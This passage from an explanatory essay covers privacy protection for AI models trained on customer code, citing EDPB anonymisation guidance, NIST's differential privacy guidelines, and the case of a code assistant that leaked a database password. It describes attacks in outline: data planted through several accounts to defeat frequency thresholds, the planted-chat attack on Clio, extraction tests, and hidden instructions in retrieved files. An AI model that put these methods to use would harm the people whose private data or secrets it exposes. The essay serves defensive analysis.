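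A frequency threshold alone can't meet this standard. As an output filter, it leaves personal data in the parameters, and the EDPB wants regulators to consider direct access to the model as well as queries. As a training data filter, it reduces what the model can memorize but keeps everything with a count of N or more, including the home address that twelve accounts posted to intimidate a woman. An average leak rate close to zero wouldn't help the company either, because the standard applies to her individually.

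Under the opinion, a company should also provide evidence, including a description of the attackers it considered and a record of who tested the model, when and how. Regulators may accept less testing for an internal model than for a public one. Successful tests against particular attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". A regulator may find that a company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance if its documents don't show that it took effective measures.

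The EDPB's newer guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), is still a draft. It came out in July and is open for consultation until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The draft follows a September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*. Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026), in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, explain that under this judgment the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. A company therefore has to consider what each likely recipient could find out. Recipients can include criminals and rogue employees, and the EDPB cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to re-identify people. A contract that forbids re-identification can support technical measures but can't replace them.

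The draft has three criteria: the data should contain no unique record of one person, nobody should be able to link it to other data about the same person, and nobody should be able to draw a meaningful inference about a particular person that depends on that person's data. One way to check the last criterion is to produce the output with and without the person's records and see whether the inference works only when they are included. Differential privacy is based on the same comparison, but the draft sets no ε.

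A fixed threshold can fail this check completely. With nine planted copies, the pattern appears only if the target's data contains it. A company that fails a criterion can still meet the legal standard by showing that nobody could realistically identify the person, but opening nine accounts isn't much of an obstacle. One of the draft's examples needs no planted data. A company's six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and the five in one team earn €480,000. Both totals would pass a minimum group size of five, but subtracting one from the other shows that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

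In another example in the draft, an attack correctly infers one employee's salary, but the attacker can't tell which of the many guesses is right. The EDPB doesn't count that as a successful attack. But in the planted-chat attack on Clio, the attacker knew which answers to trust. By this reasoning, the attack's low average success wouldn't be a defence, although restricting who can see the output might be.

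Under the draft, a dataset counts as anonymous only if the protection works for everybody in it, and a company shouldn't call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

These rules protect people, but a firm's database password may not relate to any particular person, even if the records in the database do. A model could therefore meet the EDPB's standard and still output the password, so the company has to make its customers a separate promise about business secrets.

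### What NIST asks of a differential privacy claim

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published the final version of its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The earlier draft (Near and Darais, 2023) described a guarantee as a pyramid, with ε at the top and the privacy unit just below it. Lower layers include the correctness of the software, the assumptions about whom to trust, and control over access to the raw data. A weakness in any layer undermines those above it, and a breach that exposes the raw data makes the guarantee worthless.

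They thought an ε of 1 or below gave strong protection in most cases, but were much less sure about the higher values, up to 20, that many deployments use. They also thought the choice of privacy unit often mattered more than ε, and recommended protecting everything a user contributes unless there is a good reason not to.

The company's method for checking the unit works well for the forked password. The method is to describe the harm as two situations an attacker wants to tell apart, then ask whether their datasets differ by only one unit. Here, either 41 repositories contain the password or none do. If the unit is a repository, the datasets differ by 41 units and the stated ε doesn't apply. It does apply if the unit is an author's work including all its copies, because the datasets then differ by one unit.

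The unit of protection is harder to choose for text. Near and Darais warned that a meaningful unit may be "difficult or impossible" to define when it's unclear whose data a text is, as with an email that one person writes about another. They also advised against building systems on differential privacy with a δ where possible, because δ can allow a complete failure in rare cases. They made an exception for finding out which categories occur in the data, which is what a noisy threshold does. A company that uses one should therefore publish and justify its δ.

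The company cannot claim differential privacy for a fixed threshold, whatever value of N it chooses. With a noisy threshold, it can make that claim only about the list of permitted patterns. Near and Darais pointed out that a private release does not reduce the risk from other releases based on the same data, and the ordinary model behind the filter is one of those other releases.

### How much proof is needed

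Researchers disagree about whether a system that protects people well in tests also needs a proof. Shortly after the planted-chat attack on Clio, the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines argued in *Research highlight* that any system its makers call privacy-preserving should meet the standard cryptographers apply to new protocols. Cryptographers don't take a protocol seriously unless its designers say what an attacker can do and analyse the protocol on that basis. He noted that Clio's creators had considered leftover personal details and harm to groups, but had missed the possibility that somebody would plant data.

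In a footnote, Desfontaines accepted that Clio might not need differential privacy, because Anthropic doesn't share the data publicly, probably has reasonable security, and analyses only a sample of conversations. He objected that the published privacy analysis relied on none of these conditions, which suggested that the design would be just as safe in a more open setting. This soon mattered, because Anthropic ran its studies for outside researchers that same spring, and restricted access becomes a weaker argument with every additional reader.

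Tamkin and colleagues defended Clio's layers as a way to get both strong privacy and useful insights from unstructured conversations. They measured little leakage, and their case for usefulness is good, since Google's differentially private alternative loses most topics at lower values of ε. Layers may well be the better choice for a tool that a few employees use to learn what people ask a chatbot, but they are a weaker choice where outsiders can plant data, as Annamalai and colleagues did.

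Desfontaines is stricter than the EDPB on large language models. In *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs*, he told Germany's federal data protection authority that a model trained on most of the web should not count as anonymous under any realistic circumstances. He estimates that a failure rate of 0.01% would still put half a million people at risk. An extraction test also gives only a lower bound on what a model has memorized, because a better attack may extract more. Desfontaines therefore recommends audits by human experts, who can invent attacks that automated tests don't include. He sells privacy consulting, so he has a financial interest in that advice, but the combined attacks that More and colleagues tried support his point about extraction tests.

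Any company can describe the attacker its protection is meant to stop, which takes only a few pages. Proving that the protection stops that attacker takes much more work, but it is worth doing when outsiders can add data, see the output and repeat their queries as often as they like. All three conditions hold for a code assistant that trains on its customers' repositories. If the company can't produce a proof, it should keep the private data out of the model.

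### Matching the protection to the purpose

The sentences in the last column are true only if the company has done what the second column describes. They include limits as well as protections because customers could otherwise overestimate the protection.

| Purpose | Protection | Privacy unit | Remaining risk | A sentence the company could publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | Careful choice of sources, deduplication, and private training as in VaultGemma | A text sequence, or a person where the developer knows who wrote what | Facts that occur in many sequences | "Our guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰ covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Information repeated in several sequences has weaker protection." |
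| Internal assistant | No training on private files, and retrieval with a permission check | No statistical unit; access depends on each file's permissions | Permissions that are too broad, and hidden instructions in files | "We do not train the model on your files. It receives only files that the person asking may open." |
| Published statistics | A noisy threshold with a limit on each person's contributions | Everything one person contributes, including copies | Secrets that a whole group shares | "Across all our releases, our guarantee for each person is ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. It does not hide facts about large groups." |
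| Copyright | Licences or exclusion, with near access-freeness as a possible extra | A work and everything derived from it | Quotations and copies that nobody traced | "Before training, we removed the listed works and every copy we found. We may have missed some quotations." |

### The password and the promise

The company that runs the assistant should tell the customer privately what it has found, without waiting to learn whether the model memorized the database password. The customer should change the password immediately and then check the database's logs for connections it can't explain, because the holders of 23 accounts at three companies have been able to read the password.

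After that, the company should replace the model. The old password no longer works, but the current model was trained on many customers' private code and may have memorized other secrets that no scanner found. The new model should train only on code that its authors published for general use, after the company has scanned it for credentials and removed duplicates. The model can then use retrieval to help each programmer with their own firm's code. Until the new model is ready, the company can limit queries and block recognizable keys in the output, but it should tell customers that the current model may still reveal private code.

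Some customers may want a model that learns from all customers' data. The company could offer private fine-tuning to those who agree, once it has tested this with forked canaries, and protect each author's work and all its copies as one unit. With only 300 customers, the noise added for privacy would probably remove most of the benefit, so this is a poor first choice.

The company can drop the N = 10 rule as a privacy measure. The purpose of retrieval is to let the assistant quote a firm's code to the firm's own programmers, and applying the rule to every answer would prevent that.

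It should also withdraw the old promise. "We do not output code found in fewer than ten sources" was accurate if each repository counted as a source, but a customer would reasonably have believed that it covered a password one developer chose. "The assistant will not reveal your secrets" would be worse, because the assistant may retrieve a file containing a secret for anyone with permission to open it. Once the new system is running, the company can say:

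> We do not train our models on your private repositories. The assistant receives your private code only when answering someone who has permission to open that code. Our training data may include code that you or others have published.

An auditor can check the first sentence against the list of training sources. The company can test the second by planting a canary in one customer's repository and trying to retrieve it from another customer's account. The third sentence covers the possibility that one of the 40 forks was public.

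None of this stops a developer from saving the new password in a repository too. The customer should keep it in a secrets manager, which supplies passwords to programs when they run, so nobody has to put it in a repository that others can fork.
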